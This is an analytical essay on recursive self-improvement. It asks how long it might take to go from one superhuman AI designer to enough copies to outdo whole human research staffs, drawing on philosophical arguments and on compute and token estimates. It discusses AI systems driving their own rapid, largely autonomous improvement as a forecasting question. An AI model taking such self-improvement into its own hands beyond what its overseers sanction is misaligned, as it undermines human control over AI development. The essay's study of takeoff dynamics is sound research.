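# Recursive self-improvement from one superhuman AI designer to many, and the time between the two stages

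## The argument and its two thresholds

Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which in turn help build even better ones. If each round speeds up the next, AI progress could accelerate sharply, an acceleration known as an intelligence explosion. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use the term for a speed-up in which years of advances happen in months or less.

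The idea is about sixty years old. I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had broken codes alongside Alan Turing during the Second World War, gave it its classic form. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined a machine that could, in Good's words, "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, he reasoned, such a machine could design better machines, and human intelligence would fall far behind. His dates were badly off. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build the machine in the twentieth century, a forecast that the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge quotes in *Technological Singularity*. The inference does not depend on the dates, though. Written out in steps, it runs:

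1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every individual human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. The machine therefore designs machines better than any individual human does.
4. It can therefore design a machine better than itself.
5. Its successor can do the same, and so can the successor's successor, until machines have left human intelligence far behind.

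Good only implies step 5. Ord (2026) states it explicitly in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, describing a first AI system that creates a second, which creates a third, with each better than the last at AI research and everything else.

The argument makes a further assumption between steps 3 and 4, and this one has more to do with timing. Large groups of people design modern AI systems, and Chan and colleagues put the research staff of a leading AI company in the thousands. An AI that outdoes the best person in such a group does not necessarily outdo the whole group.

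An invented example shows how far apart the two thresholds can be. Suppose a company employs 2,000 researchers, its best researcher does the work of ten average ones, and a new machine does twice the work of the best. The machine surpasses every researcher, but it adds the equivalent of only 20 average researchers, or one per cent of the staff. Working alone, it would take a hundred times as long as the staff to produce the next machine. A hundred such machines would match the staff, provided that the work divides perfectly among them. Good's conclusion may therefore be true while the explosion is still some way off, and how far off depends on how long it takes to go from one machine to a hundred.

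Three years before his famous paper, Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, suggested that machines would communicate so closely as to act as one, and would have an advantage over human committees, whose members must rely on speech. With tight enough communication, he wrote, it would be "a matter of definition whether we had one machine or several". He also raised the possibility that a brain above a certain size might run into insuperable problems of organisation, as firms and countries can, though he thought the evidence for such a limit had better explanations. He did not ask how long it would take to get from one machine to enough of them.

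### The individual threshold, the collective threshold and the interval

An AI designer is an AI system that does the research and engineering needed to build better AI systems. The individual threshold is the point at which one such system designs AI better than the best single human researcher. The collective threshold is the point at which AI systems together design AI better than all the humans working on AI combined. The interval is the calendar time from the individual threshold to the collective one.

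"All the humans working on it" can mean at least three groups. The smallest is the research staff of one company. Once a company's AI systems outdo its own staff, its progress no longer depends mainly on how many people it can hire. The second group is the whole field, which includes every rival company, university laboratory and independent researcher whose published ideas each company borrows. A company's AI systems could outdo its own staff and still produce less than the field does. The largest group is civilisation, which includes the people who make the chips, generate the electricity and train the next researchers. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion*, a survey of the arguments, use this largest group, placing the end point of the process at machines that surpass humanity as a whole.

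The AI researcher Richard Ngo has proposed a notation that puts these groups on one scale. In *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches humans at all kinds of tasks), he calls a system a (t,n)-AGI if it beats any group of n humans working together on tasks for time t. The individual threshold is n = 1, and one company's staff is an n in the thousands. Ngo thinks of superintelligence as a system that beats eight billion people working together for a year. The length of the task matters as well as the size of the group, since a system can beat every human at jobs that take an afternoon and still lose to an ordinary researcher over a year. Chan and colleagues report that the best current systems complete AI research tasks that take human experts hours to days, whereas designing a new AI system takes a team many months.

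Other common terms blur the distinction between the individual and collective thresholds. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* points out that recent literature often defines AGI as a level of ability that no human has and that only a large group of top experts would have if combined. A machine that met this definition would already be well past the individual threshold. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) defines superintelligence by comparison with large organisations of humans, which makes it a collective threshold. A forecast for "AGI" or "superintelligence" is therefore hard to use as evidence about the interval between the two thresholds unless we know which group of humans the forecaster had in mind.

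Some critics doubt that there are thresholds to cross. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue that intelligence has many dimensions and depends on relations among minds, so it need not be clearly below or above the human level. Comparing humans and AI systems on a single job, the design of AI, partly answers this objection because the outputs of a job can be compared. But the job has many parts, and AI systems are better at some than others. According to Chan and colleagues, AI systems already predict which research ideas will succeed better than human experts do in some situations. Yet GPT-6, OpenAI's current flagship model, fails some research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete. The individual threshold will probably be crossed over a period of time rather than on a single date, as AI systems take over one part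 of the job after another.

### Why a trained model comes in copies

The length of the interval depends heavily on the fact that a trained AI model, unlike a human expert, can be copied with all its skills. Training sets the model's parameters, the many numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. It is slow and expensive, and Chan and colleagues say a large training run currently takes three months or more. Running the model, called inference, means loading the finished parameters onto chips and computing outputs from them. Anyone who has the parameter file can therefore run a second copy by loading it onto a second set of chips.

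Human experts can't be copied this way. Students who attend the same lectures must each learn the material separately, and every new researcher takes about twenty-five years of upbringing and education. A developer pays to train a model only once, however many copies of it run. After that, the limit on the number of copies is inference compute, the computing power available for running trained models.

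AI labour can therefore grow in three ways, which Chan and colleagues compress into the phrase "larger, smarter, and faster".

A developer can run more copies of the model by buying more chips or by reducing the compute each copy needs. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) likens gains in efficiency, the amount of work done per unit of compute, to population growth among automated researchers.

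Each copy can run faster, so that it does a month of human thinking in a day. When each step depends on the result of the one before, making the copies ten times faster helps more than having ten times as many. But Hutter (2012) argues in *Can Intelligence Explode?* that a speed explosion, measured in physical time, need not be an intelligence explosion, and that minds sped up at the same pace as everything around them would notice only ordinary progress. Speed also doesn't help a copy while it waits for an experiment to finish.

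The copies can also get better. A more capable model can do tasks that its predecessor could not do at all. Getting one normally takes new training, so the pace of improvement depends on how long training takes. Chan and colleagues mention that improving the same model repeatedly after its main training is a partial way around this.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, author of *Superintelligence*, draws a similar distinction between forms of superintelligence. According to the reading-group summary *Superintelligence 5*, he thinks each form is especially good at different tasks but could eventually produce the others.

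One of the main disagreements in the subject is whether the three kinds of growth can substitute for one another. In a common way of modelling research, enough low-productivity researchers can replace any high-productivity one, so enough copies of a weak model can replace a strong model or a gifted human. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* questions this with the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models, because it is not obvious that any number of ordinary researchers would have done the same. Discussing their own model, Chan and colleagues also concede that an extremely large number of mediocre researchers may not add up to one genius.

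Ord says that models in which AI labour grows only because the software gets more efficient describe a "labour explosion", and that an intelligence explosion proper has yet to be modelled. He still thinks these models are useful as something like a lower bound, because an AI workforce that can increase its own numbers can also choose to work on making itself more intelligent.

The interval depends on whether copies substitute freely for talent. If they do, a developer can go from the individual to the collective threshold by adding chips or cutting running costs. If they don't, some of the work that separates the two thresholds has to wait for a better model, so the interval includes at least one generation time, the time needed to get from an AI system to its improved successor.

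### Three possible orders of events

In the order closest to Good's picture, one superhuman AI designer comes first and many come later. This happens if the first system is so expensive to run that its developer can afford only a few copies, or if additional copies mostly interfere with one another. The interval then lasts until running costs fall, new chips arrive or a better successor appears.

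Both thresholds may also be reached at the same time. A developer that has just trained a model usually owns enough hardware to run it in bulk, because training takes a great deal of computing power and the developer has customers to serve. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI reaches expert level at running costs like today's, a single developer's present compute could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. Compared with a staff of thousands, that is so many that there would be almost no time between the two thresholds.

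That estimate depends heavily on the condition about running costs. If the first superhuman designer cost a thousand times as much to run as today's systems, the estimate would fall from millions to thousands, about the size of the human staff the designer is meant to outperform. The estimate also gives only the size of the workforce, and a workforce a thousand times larger may not do a thousand times as much research.

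In the remaining order, the reverse of Good's, many AI researchers, each weaker than the best human, might together outdo the human researchers before any single one of them could beat the best person. The interval, measured from the individual threshold, would then be negative. *From AGI to ASI* raises the possibility that it is easier to increase the collective intelligence of groups of AI systems than to improve individual models, much as human groups achieve more than individuals by working in parallel and combining different skills. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas go further, rejecting the picture of a single vast mind improving itself. They expect the coming change to be "plural, social", as they think earlier leaps in intelligence were.

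Current practice fits this order in one respect, because companies already use large numbers of AI systems while individual systems still have plain weaknesses. Chan and colleagues describe research staff at leading companies handing core tasks to teams of AI systems, and Anthropic counts the agents it has at work. Even for one company, this is some way short of the collective threshold, because people still direct the work and step in when it fails. If the doubters are right about genius, no number of today's agents would reach that threshold.

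### Why the order matters for takeoff speed

Takeoff speed is how fast AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. If one superhuman designer comes well before many, everyone can see for a while that a machine has passed the best researcher, though overall progress has barely quickened. A company or a government could use that time. If both thresholds fall together, the research workforce multiplies as soon as a new model can be put to work, a step that Chan and colleagues describe as almost immediate for software. If many AI systems speed up research before any single one beats the best human, the acceleration is more spread out. Much of it would already have happened by the time a single system passed that mark, so passing it would change less than Good supposed.

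Even an interval of zero does not mean an instant takeoff. Suppose a new generation of AI takes nine months of research and three of training. If unlimited copies cut the research time to nothing, training would still take three months, and progress would be four times faster. Some models of recursive self-improvement imply that capability would shoot towards infinity at a finite date. Ord argues mathematically that this requires the generation time to shrink towards zero, and that larger gains each round are not enough. *From AGI to ASI* likewise stresses that training, experiments and hardware would still take time and money after full automation. More efficient methods would ease the limit by letting a system reach a given level with less training, but Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far such methods can go.

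The slow steps most constrain a software intelligence explosion, a self-sustaining acceleration that comes from better software alone while the stock of computing hardware stays fixed. With fixed hardware, the copies also compete for chips with the experiments they need to run. A large workforce of copies can then do more thinking than the human staff and still have to wait for experiments to test its ideas.

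The length of the interval therefore depends on a few quantities, which different kinds of evidence can establish with different degrees of precision. Compute estimates help show how many copies a developer could run on the first day. Economic models and the historical record of research help estimate how much adding researchers speeds up the work. In chess, forecasting and mathematics, machines have already passed single experts, and in some cases groups, so these fields provide actual intervals, though for tasks far more clearly defined than AI research. Experiments with teams of agents test directly whether many weak systems can do the work of a strong one, and company records show how much of the research AI systems do now. The philosophical debate, the oldest of these sources, is mostly useful for judging whether a comparison with one human is the right place to start.

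## Philosophical arguments about one designer and many

Good compared one machine with one person, and the most careful philosophical restatement of his argument starts from the same comparison. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, divided the argument into premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say where it goes wrong. He begins with three grades of system. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument then runs:

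1. There will be AI.
2. If there is AI, there will soon be AI+.
3. If there is AI+, there will soon be AI++.
4. Therefore, there will be AI++.

AI+ is close to the individual threshold, though it concerns intelligence in general and not only the design of AI. The collective threshold has no name in this scheme, but it presumably falls between AI+ and AI++. When Chalmers says the step from AI+ to AI++ would happen "soon", he means within decades, though he thinks "within years" would also be reasonable.

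### Extending the method that worked

Chalmers defends the step from AI to AI+ using the idea of an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. If a learning algorithm produces a human-level system, its designers can improve the algorithm or extend the training. He thinks ordinary programming and artificial evolution are also extendible. Human reproduction is not, because doing it better would not produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation, the simulation of a particular human brain in software, is not clearly extendible either, because a more accurate emulation is still an emulation of the same person.

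Brain emulation shows that a method can allow copying without being extendible. Suppose a company could emulate one good AI researcher and run ten thousand copies. Together, the copies might outdo every human in the field, although none was better than the original researcher. Chalmers mentions that emulated brains running in large clusters might reach AI+ much faster than we could. In that case, the collective threshold would come before the individual one, and the emulations would build the first AI+ together.

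Today's developers use machine learning, which passes Chalmers's test, so the step from AI+ to AI++ is harder to defend. It depends on what he calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He admits that this might fail, with a 10 per cent gain in one generation producing only 5 per cent in the next and 2.5 per cent in the one after. If the gains kept halving, intelligence would never rise more than about 21 per cent above its starting level.

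In the invented company with 2,000 researchers, the first superhuman designer does the work of 20 of them. To match the staff on its own, it would have to become a hundred times more productive. If its gains kept halving, it never would. With steady gains of 10 per cent per generation, it would need 49 generations, or about twelve years at three months each. Even if its productivity doubled every generation, it would need seven generations, or 21 months. A hundred copies of the original designer would match the staff on the first day if they could divide the work perfectly. The proportionality thesis therefore matters a great deal for how far an explosion goes but much less for the length of the interval, provided that copies are cheap and work well together.

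Chalmers answers the worry about diminishing returns by comparing Alan Turing with an average human. He suggests that the difference between them is small on a wide enough scale, yet Turing could design a computer and the average human could design nothing of importance. This is some evidence that small differences in ability lead to large differences in design work. But it compares one individual with another, and the time between one superhuman AI designer and many depends on how one individual compares with thousands.

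### Who counts as the first designer

Chalmers also gives a formal version, which replaces the disputed idea of general intelligence with a single capacity, G, such as programming ability. The argument works if humans can create a system with more G than they have, and if every increase in G brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems with G. He then sets up a chain of designers and labels the first one "us".

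It isn't clear whether "us" means the best human or all humans working together. If it means all humans together, the first machine in the chain must already surpass the whole workforce. The interval between the two stages then comes before the explosion starts, and the argument covers it only by assuming that humans can build such a machine. If "us" means the best individual, a machine slightly better than that person would have to, by itself, design better systems than everyone together can. Nothing in the argument makes that plausible.

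A defender of Chalmers could reply that the lone machine would manage it eventually, because a system can have a capacity without using it by any particular time. I think this reply works, but it gives up the claim that superintelligence will come soon and defends only the conclusion that it will come. Chalmers bases the claim about timing on a separate assumption, that AI+ systems will run on hardware much faster than our own. He addresses the number of AI designers only in a footnote, which credits the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff with discussing a "population explosion" of artificial AI researchers.

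### Bostrom's two baselines and the crossover

Chapter 4 of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* plots the ability of the most advanced machine against time, with horizontal lines for the levels it passes. One line, the human baseline, is the ability of a representative adult with the information and tools available in a developed country. Another, the civilisation baseline, is the combined intellectual ability of humanity. Bostrom fixes both at their 2014 levels, so they don't rise as people get better tools.

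On Bostrom's graph, the interval measured against civilisation is roughly the time the curve takes to climb from the human baseline to the civilisation baseline. The match isn't exact, because the human baseline is an ordinary adult, a much lower bar than the best AI researcher, and because Bostrom is measuring general ability rather than skill at AI research. Between the baselines he marks a crossover, after which the system's own work drives most of its further improvement. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, describes the crossover as the point where a project's inputs are mostly its own outputs.

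The crossover need not lie between the baselines, because it depends on how much outside effort goes into the system. Bostrom calls this effort optimisation power and adds up the contributions of the system itself, the project's staff and the rest of the world. The crossover comes when the system contributes more than the staff and the world combined. If outsiders contribute little, a system could reach the crossover while it was no better than a modest team. If the project draws on ideas from the whole field, the system would have to be much stronger.

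Bostrom's model of the speed is a single ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Recalcitrance is how hard it is to make the system more intelligent. In one worked example, Bostrom supposes that steady human effort doubles a system's ability every 18 months, and that recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion as ability rises. If I is the system's ability, c the outside effort and t the time, this gives

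dI/dt = (c + I) × I

At the crossover I equals c, so the total effort has doubled. The next doubling takes seven and a half months, and ability approaches infinity at 18 months. Bostrom adds that physical limits would stop the growth before then.

His example begins at the crossover, when the interval is already over, at least for the project's own staff. The same equation can be used to estimate the time before that. If c is the work of the 2,000 researchers and one machine starts out doing the work of 20, the machine takes about eight and a half years to match the staff. Human effort alone would have raised it to that level in ten years, so the feedback that causes the rapid growth at the end shortens the wait by only about a year and a half. Running ten copies from the start would cut the wait to under four years, and running a hundred would remove it, again assuming that the copies' work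 simply adds up.

These numbers are invented and the model is very simple. Depending on the number of copies, it can give an interval of most of a decade or none at all. The graph can't serve as a forecast for the same reason. Its time axis has no units, and *Superintelligence 6* describes the curve's shape as "probably intended an example rather than a prediction". Bostrom says his worked growth paths are illustrations. He allows the whole takeoff to last anywhere from minutes to centuries, though he considers a fast or moderate one (years at most) more likely than a slow one.

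The guide also reconstructs his argument in ten steps and finds it unconvincing. It describes the most controversial step as the claim that either the crossover is close to human level or growth becomes explosive before it. A commenter on the guide accepted that interest and funding would increase once AI reached human level, but doubted that one project would therefore come to rival the world in producing useful inputs for itself. Effort devoted to particular technologies often rises without that happening. The argument lacks a reason to expect the system's contribution to jump, and copying is the best candidate.

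### The copying argument

The AI researchers Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel made copying central to the case. Loosemore and Goertzel (2011), in *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, date the start of the explosion to the day when "a sufficiently well qualified AGI turns up for work" at an AI laboratory. By this they mean a system that can compete with the best human minds, which puts their starting point near the individual threshold. Their argument comes to this:

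1. Such an AI could learn to be a world expert in AI research.
2. Its owners could copy it with everything it had learned.
3. AI research splits into many parts, which different copies could work on at the same time.
4. Therefore, one artificial expert could quickly become a large community of experts, which would improve AI much faster than one expert could.

Copying a trained model is now routine, so the remaining doubts are about how many copies its owners could afford and how well the copies would work together.

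Loosemore and Goertzel think that if the first such AI needed a world-class supercomputer, people could build perhaps hundreds of the machines with a massive effort, but probably not a million in a couple of years. They expect this to slow only the early part of the intelligence explosion, since the copies would help to design cheaper hardware. How much it would lengthen the interval depends on which human group the copies have to match. A few hundred copies would be more than enough to match the invented company's 2,000 researchers, but they might fall well short of the whole field.

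They are less convincing about the copies' ability to work in parallel. They argue that communication between copies would rarely slow the work, because the copies could always work on separate parts of the problem. They acknowledge that experiments might be harder to speed up, since some processes take a fixed time however many people work on them. But they reply that laboratories complain about the price of good scientists, not about the slowness of nature, and that it would be a strange coincidence if both were limiting research at once.

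A laboratory that can spend on either researchers or equipment will divide its budget so that an extra pound does as much good spent on one as on the other. As a result, both will be scarce at the same time. If the laboratory then gained a million free researchers, equipment would be the bottleneck. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* treats limited computing power for experiments and slow training runs as two major obstacles to a software intelligence explosion. It still says that AI systems able to automate all of AI development could possibly produce dramatically more advanced successors within months.

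Copies of one expert may be worth less than a community of different experts, because a hundred copies of the same researcher might all overlook the same idea. Bostrom's partial answer, given for emulated brains, is that each copy can train in a different field, so the copies need not stay alike. He thinks a single brain might even be enough to supply the whole workforce.

Another objection is that the number of copies might not increase suddenly at all. Bostrom thinks human-level software might arrive when there is already enough hardware to run vast numbers of copies, which he calls a hardware overhang. In another comment beneath *Superintelligence 6*, a reader asks why that hardware would still be idle. If extra computers are cheap and useful, developers would probably have used them already to make a less capable system stronger. Someone else replies that a system might have to reach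 a certain level before it could use the extra hardware, but then the sudden jump to that level needs explaining. If there is no such jump, large numbers of weak AI researchers would already be at work before any single system beat the best human, and the first superhuman designer would join them.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky on who does the innovating

The copying argument assumes the AI company does all its research itself. The economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed about this in a long debate that began on a blog in 2008 and later appeared as a book. Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, whose tools are good for making better tools. He also discussed Douglas Engelbart, the computing pioneer who hoped to build a set of tools that would rapidly improve itself.

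Hanson argues, roughly, that tools for making tools are nothing new, and that none has allowed its inventor to outgrow the rest of the economy. Each one speeds up only a small part of the work that goes into its successor. Other people do the rest, and they also copy and improve on the inventor's ideas. He concludes that, unless AI is different, no single project will pull far ahead of the world. *Superintelligence 6* notes that he repeated the criticism in his review of Bostrom's book.

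The guide uses Google as an example. If Google made searching the internet 10 per cent faster, and its employees spent 0.5 per cent of their working time on searches, the company would save 0.05 per cent of its labour. Its next improvement would then arrive only 1.0005 times as fast. If Google's products also organised its employees' thoughts and handled all their other work, a 10 per cent improvement to everything might make the company nearly 10 per cent more productive, and the feedback would be noticeable.

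Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist and Hanson's opponent in the debate, thought AI was different largely for this reason. A search engine speeds up one of a designer's tasks, whereas an AI that redesigns itself improves the designer, and so improves every task the designer does. This is a good reply for a system that can do the whole job. If a system does only part of the job, Hanson's calculation still applies, and progress depends on the people who do the rest.

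Yudkowsky developed his side further in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), where he asks how much extra cognitive ability a system gains by using the ability it already has to improve itself. He takes human evolution as evidence that these returns need not fall off steeply, because our ancestors' brains grew several times larger after their line split from the chimpanzees', and their abilities grew enormously. He also points out that whether an AI can compete with the human population depends on how efficiently large groups of humans work in parallel. People exchange ideas through slow speech and writing, so a thousand of them may achieve far less than a thousand times what one person can.

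If he is right, the collective threshold is lower than the headcount suggests, and the interval is shorter. But this holds only if the machines coordinate better than we do. Copies that communicate in text and duplicate each other's work would lose efficiency too. Evolution is a poor guide to the interval in particular, because it shows the value of better brains, and a developer can't get a better brain just by running more copies of the one it has.

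Hanson's argument has little bearing on whether a company's AI systems could quickly outdo that company's own staff. It does give a good reason to expect a delay before one company's systems outdo the whole field, because the company would have to replace all the ideas it now gets from outside for free. The argument is also compatible with a very short interval before AI systems collectively overtake the human field, since this could happen without any one company getting far ahead if rival companies all had systems of similar quality.

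### Chollet and the claim that civilisation does the thinking

François Chollet, an AI researcher, argues in his essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017) that most of our intelligence lies outside our brains, in language, books, tools and institutions. Billions of people have lived, and none has designed an intelligence greater than their own without help, which he takes as strong evidence that no human brain can do so alone. If we ever build one, he expects it to be the work of civilisation over many generations. He concludes that a machine somewhat more intelligent than a person would be one more contributor to a very large joint effort and wouldn't set off an intelligence explosion.

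This is the best argument for doubting that the individual threshold matters much by itself. The physicist David Deutsch had expressed a similar doubt in a passage quoted in *Criticisms of intelligence explosion*, a collection of objections and replies. He saw no reason to single out AI, since "we already have billions of humans". The reply given there is that digital minds are faster, can be copied and can coordinate their goals. Also, few of those billions of humans work on AI, whereas a developer could assign every copy to it.

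Yudkowsky also wrote a reply to Chollet. He has long compared humans with chimpanzees, whose brains differ from ours much less than their achievements do. Civilisation helps only a mind that can use it, so a chimpanzee in a library gains very little. A mind that could use the library better than we do might gain much more from it. Chollet would still be right that our achievements depend heavily on civilisation, but that doesn't show how much more a better mind could achieve with it.

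The objection also loses some of its force because developers train today's models on an enormous amount of human writing. A model therefore starts with much of the knowledge that Chollet places outside the brain, and copies can supply the numbers that a single brain lacks. But the model doesn't come with laboratories, chip factories or the practical skills that nobody has written down. His argument still suggests that AI systems would have to work through human institutions for some time to get these. Matching civilisation is therefore a much more distant threshold than matching the staff of a company that designs software.

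### Does a society of AI agents remove the first stage?

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (*Science*, March 2026), Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas reject the idea of a single self-improving mind because of a view of human intelligence close to Chollet's. In their example, a Sumerian scribe kept grain accounts without understanding what they did for the economy, so the system was more intelligent than he was. They attribute earlier leaps in intelligence to social organisation and expect the next explosion to follow the same pattern, coming from billions of people interacting with far larger numbers of AI agents.

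Their group also found evidence inside the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. The models improved by simulating debates among different perspectives that questioned and checked one another, not just by thinking for longer. To test whether this mattered, the researchers deliberately strengthened the conversational pattern. They report that it accounts for the models' advantage on hard problems. Training that rewarded only correct answers also made the pattern more common.

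None of this rules out the first stage. A single AI system can still be better or worse than the best human at designing AI, whether or not it debates with itself, and Chalmers's formal version of the argument requires only a capacity like this. The findings about internal debate could even support Good's picture, since they suggest that one system can have some of the benefits of a group without other systems.

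The historical pattern is also weaker evidence than it looks. Until now nobody has been able to redesign an individual brain, so improvements within recorded history had to come from organisation. That tells us little about minds that designers can retrain every few months. Before recorded history, brains did improve. The paper cites the finding that primate intelligence grew with the size of social groups, but the theory behind that finding links larger groups to larger brains, so social life and better brains seem to have developed together.

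Their account does have force on the order of events and on what we should count. They describe agents that start copies of themselves, give each copy a subtask and combine the results. If an agent routinely does this, the difference between one designer and many depends on where we draw the boundary of a single designer, much as Good suspected when he wrote that machines in close communication might count as one or as several. The threshold for one superhuman designer is then meaningful only for a fixed amount of computing power. It is crossed when an AI system with that much computing power designs AI better than the best person does. Their account gives no dates, and it would fit the two stages arriving together, in reverse order, or so gradually that nobody noticed either one.

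### What the arguments leave to measurement

The interval can be zero only if the developer can run enough copies at once, which depends on how much computing power each copy needs. Even in Loosemore and Goertzel's case of an expensive supercomputer, the developer might be able to run enough copies to match its own staff, if each were as productive as they suppose. The same hardware might leave it well short of matching the whole field. Settling the question requires knowing how much computing power one copy uses while doing research at the level of the best human, compared with how much the developer owns and how much it needs to keep for experiments.

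The value of those copies depends on how much research gains from parallel work. Loosemore and Goertzel expect the copies to find enough separate problems to stay busy, but the limits on experiments suggest that many would end up waiting. Settling this requires comparing the same research programme with more and fewer workers, human or artificial, while keeping the computing power for experiments the same, because reflecting on what research is like isn't enough. Answering Hanson's question about outside ideas requires a similar comparison of how fast a company progresses with and without what its rivals publish.

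Whether copying is enough depends on whether quantity can replace quality. The next sections treat this question formally. A direct test would be to give many copies of a weaker model a research problem that a stronger model can solve, and keep adding copies until they solve it or their results stop improving.

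## Estimates of how many copies could run at once

Loosemore and Goertzel had to guess how many copies of the first expert machine its owners could afford. Today, the size of the largest AI companies makes a rough calculation possible, and Chan and colleagues set one out in the supplement to their paper. They count in tokens, the pieces of text, usually a little shorter than a word, that a language model reads and writes:

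researcher-equivalents = tokens the developer can generate per day / tokens needed for one researcher-day

Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has capacity for about 10^13 (ten trillion) tokens a day, and that a researcher-day, meaning a task that would take a human researcher eight hours, uses about 5 × 10^5 (half a million) tokens. Dividing the first number by the second gives 2 × 10^7, or 20 million researcher-equivalents. Because a researcher-day might use ten times more or fewer tokens, they give a range of 2 million to 200 million.

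For a company with a staff of 2,000, the central estimate works out to 10,000 AI researchers for every human researcher, and the bottom of the range to 1,000.

### Where the numbers come from

The method follows *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, an October 2025 estimate by Jean-Stanislas Denain, Anson Ho and Jaime Sevilla for Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI progress. They estimated the supply of tokens in two ways.

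Based on press reports, OpenAI had an estimated 480,000 H100 equivalents (the H100 is a widely used Nvidia chip) for running models, about 44 per cent of its computing power. Assuming the chips do only 5 to 30 per cent of the calculation they are theoretically capable of, that is enough for 10 to 100 trillion GPT-5 tokens a day. A second estimate, based on usage, is about 20 trillion tokens a day. This counts four billion ChatGPT messages a day at four thousand tokens each, plus a quarter as many tokens again for software developers who use the models directly.

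The number of tokens in a human working day is harder to estimate. People think at around 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in eight hours. At that rate, OpenAI's capacity would equal 80 million workers. But a token from a model may not do as much as a token's worth of human thought. A second estimate therefore uses software tasks on which METR, an organisation that tests AI capabilities, compares models with people. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, which would make the capacity equal to between 2.4 million and 24 million workers. Combining the approaches gave a median of 7 million workers, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

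An older method divides a company's computing power by an estimate of the human brain's, which gives only about 100,000 AI workers for OpenAI. Nobody knows the brain's computing power with any precision, so this number deserves little weight. It is still about ten times the number of people working at all the frontier AI companies combined, which Epoch AI puts at roughly 10,000.

A newer estimate starts from computer memory. An agent on a long task must keep a long history available, and moving that history in and out of memory can slow a chip more than the calculations do. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, a page of research summaries, includes an October 2026 estimate that all the memory shipped worldwide for AI chips through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million frontier-model agents at once. According to the same page, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30 per cent of global AI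 compute in 2025. A company with a tenth of the memory could therefore run about 3 to 17 million agents, which is close to the estimates from tokens.

### Would a superhuman designer cost more to run?

The token estimates assume that an expert-level system costs about as much to run as today's systems do. If a day's work by the first superhuman designer costs m times what Chan and colleagues assume, the developer can run 2 × 10^7 / m researcher-equivalents. These at least match a staff of 2,000 in number if m is 10,000 or less, and all 10,000 people at the frontier companies if m is 2,000 or less.

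The figure of half a million tokens is already dated. It is the average that models of the time generated in runs of up to eight hours on RE-Bench, a 2024 benchmark of AI research tasks. A model can use that many tokens without doing an expert's day of work. GPT-5 used the equivalent of 800,000 to 8 million tokens per working day on the METR tasks, so m may already be between 2 and 16. That would leave 1 million to 13 million researcher-equivalents.

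Prices are another way to check the estimate. *PCF All The Way Down* (2026), which itemises the cost of the AI work behind it, lists OpenAI's rates for its GPT-6 Sol model as $10 per million output tokens, $2 per million input tokens, and $0.20 per million input tokens that the system has already stored. The half a million output tokens in a researcher-day would therefore cost $5. But an agent also uses input tokens, because it rereads its files and earlier steps every time it acts. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) found that in coding tasks, output made up about 3 per cent of the tokens and about half of the cost at the list prices of another model, Kimi K3. With the same mix, a researcher-day on GPT-6 Sol would cost about $10.

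Epoch AI estimates that a software engineer earns $50 to $100 an hour, or $400 to $800 a day. If the first superhuman designer cost as much per day as an engineer, m would be between 40 and 80, and the developer could still run at least 250,000 copies. At an m of 10,000, a researcher-day would cost about $100,000.

Spending this much may be realistic, because something similar has happened before. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model at a high setting on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, according to *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025). If a person needs five minutes per puzzle, running o3 on the puzzles a person could solve in a working day would have cost nearly $300,000, which corresponds to an m of almost 30,000. A developer that wants to be first to reach some level of ability may be willing to pay that much for a demonstration.

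There are also reasons to expect hard tasks to need a lot of computation at first. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, a reply to Ord, agrees with him that if a model can solve a task by thinking for longer, spending compute on the extra thinking is often more efficient than spending it on more training. It adds that harder tasks often need more steps. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best available model on three standard benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year. If research followed the same trend for three years, m would be between 27 and about 5,800. But the trend is based on only a handful of record-setting models for each benchmark, and the cost of answering exam questions may be a poor guide to the cost of a day's research.

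Model size alone is unlikely to make m very large. Gundlach and colleagues take the computing power needed to run a model to be roughly proportional to the square root of the computing power used to train it. A training run a hundred times larger would therefore increase the computing power needed per token only tenfold, and raising m to 10,000 this way would require a training run a hundred million times larger. A designer that takes an extreme amount of computing power to run would more likely be one that thinks for a very long time, or makes a very large number of attempts and keeps the best.

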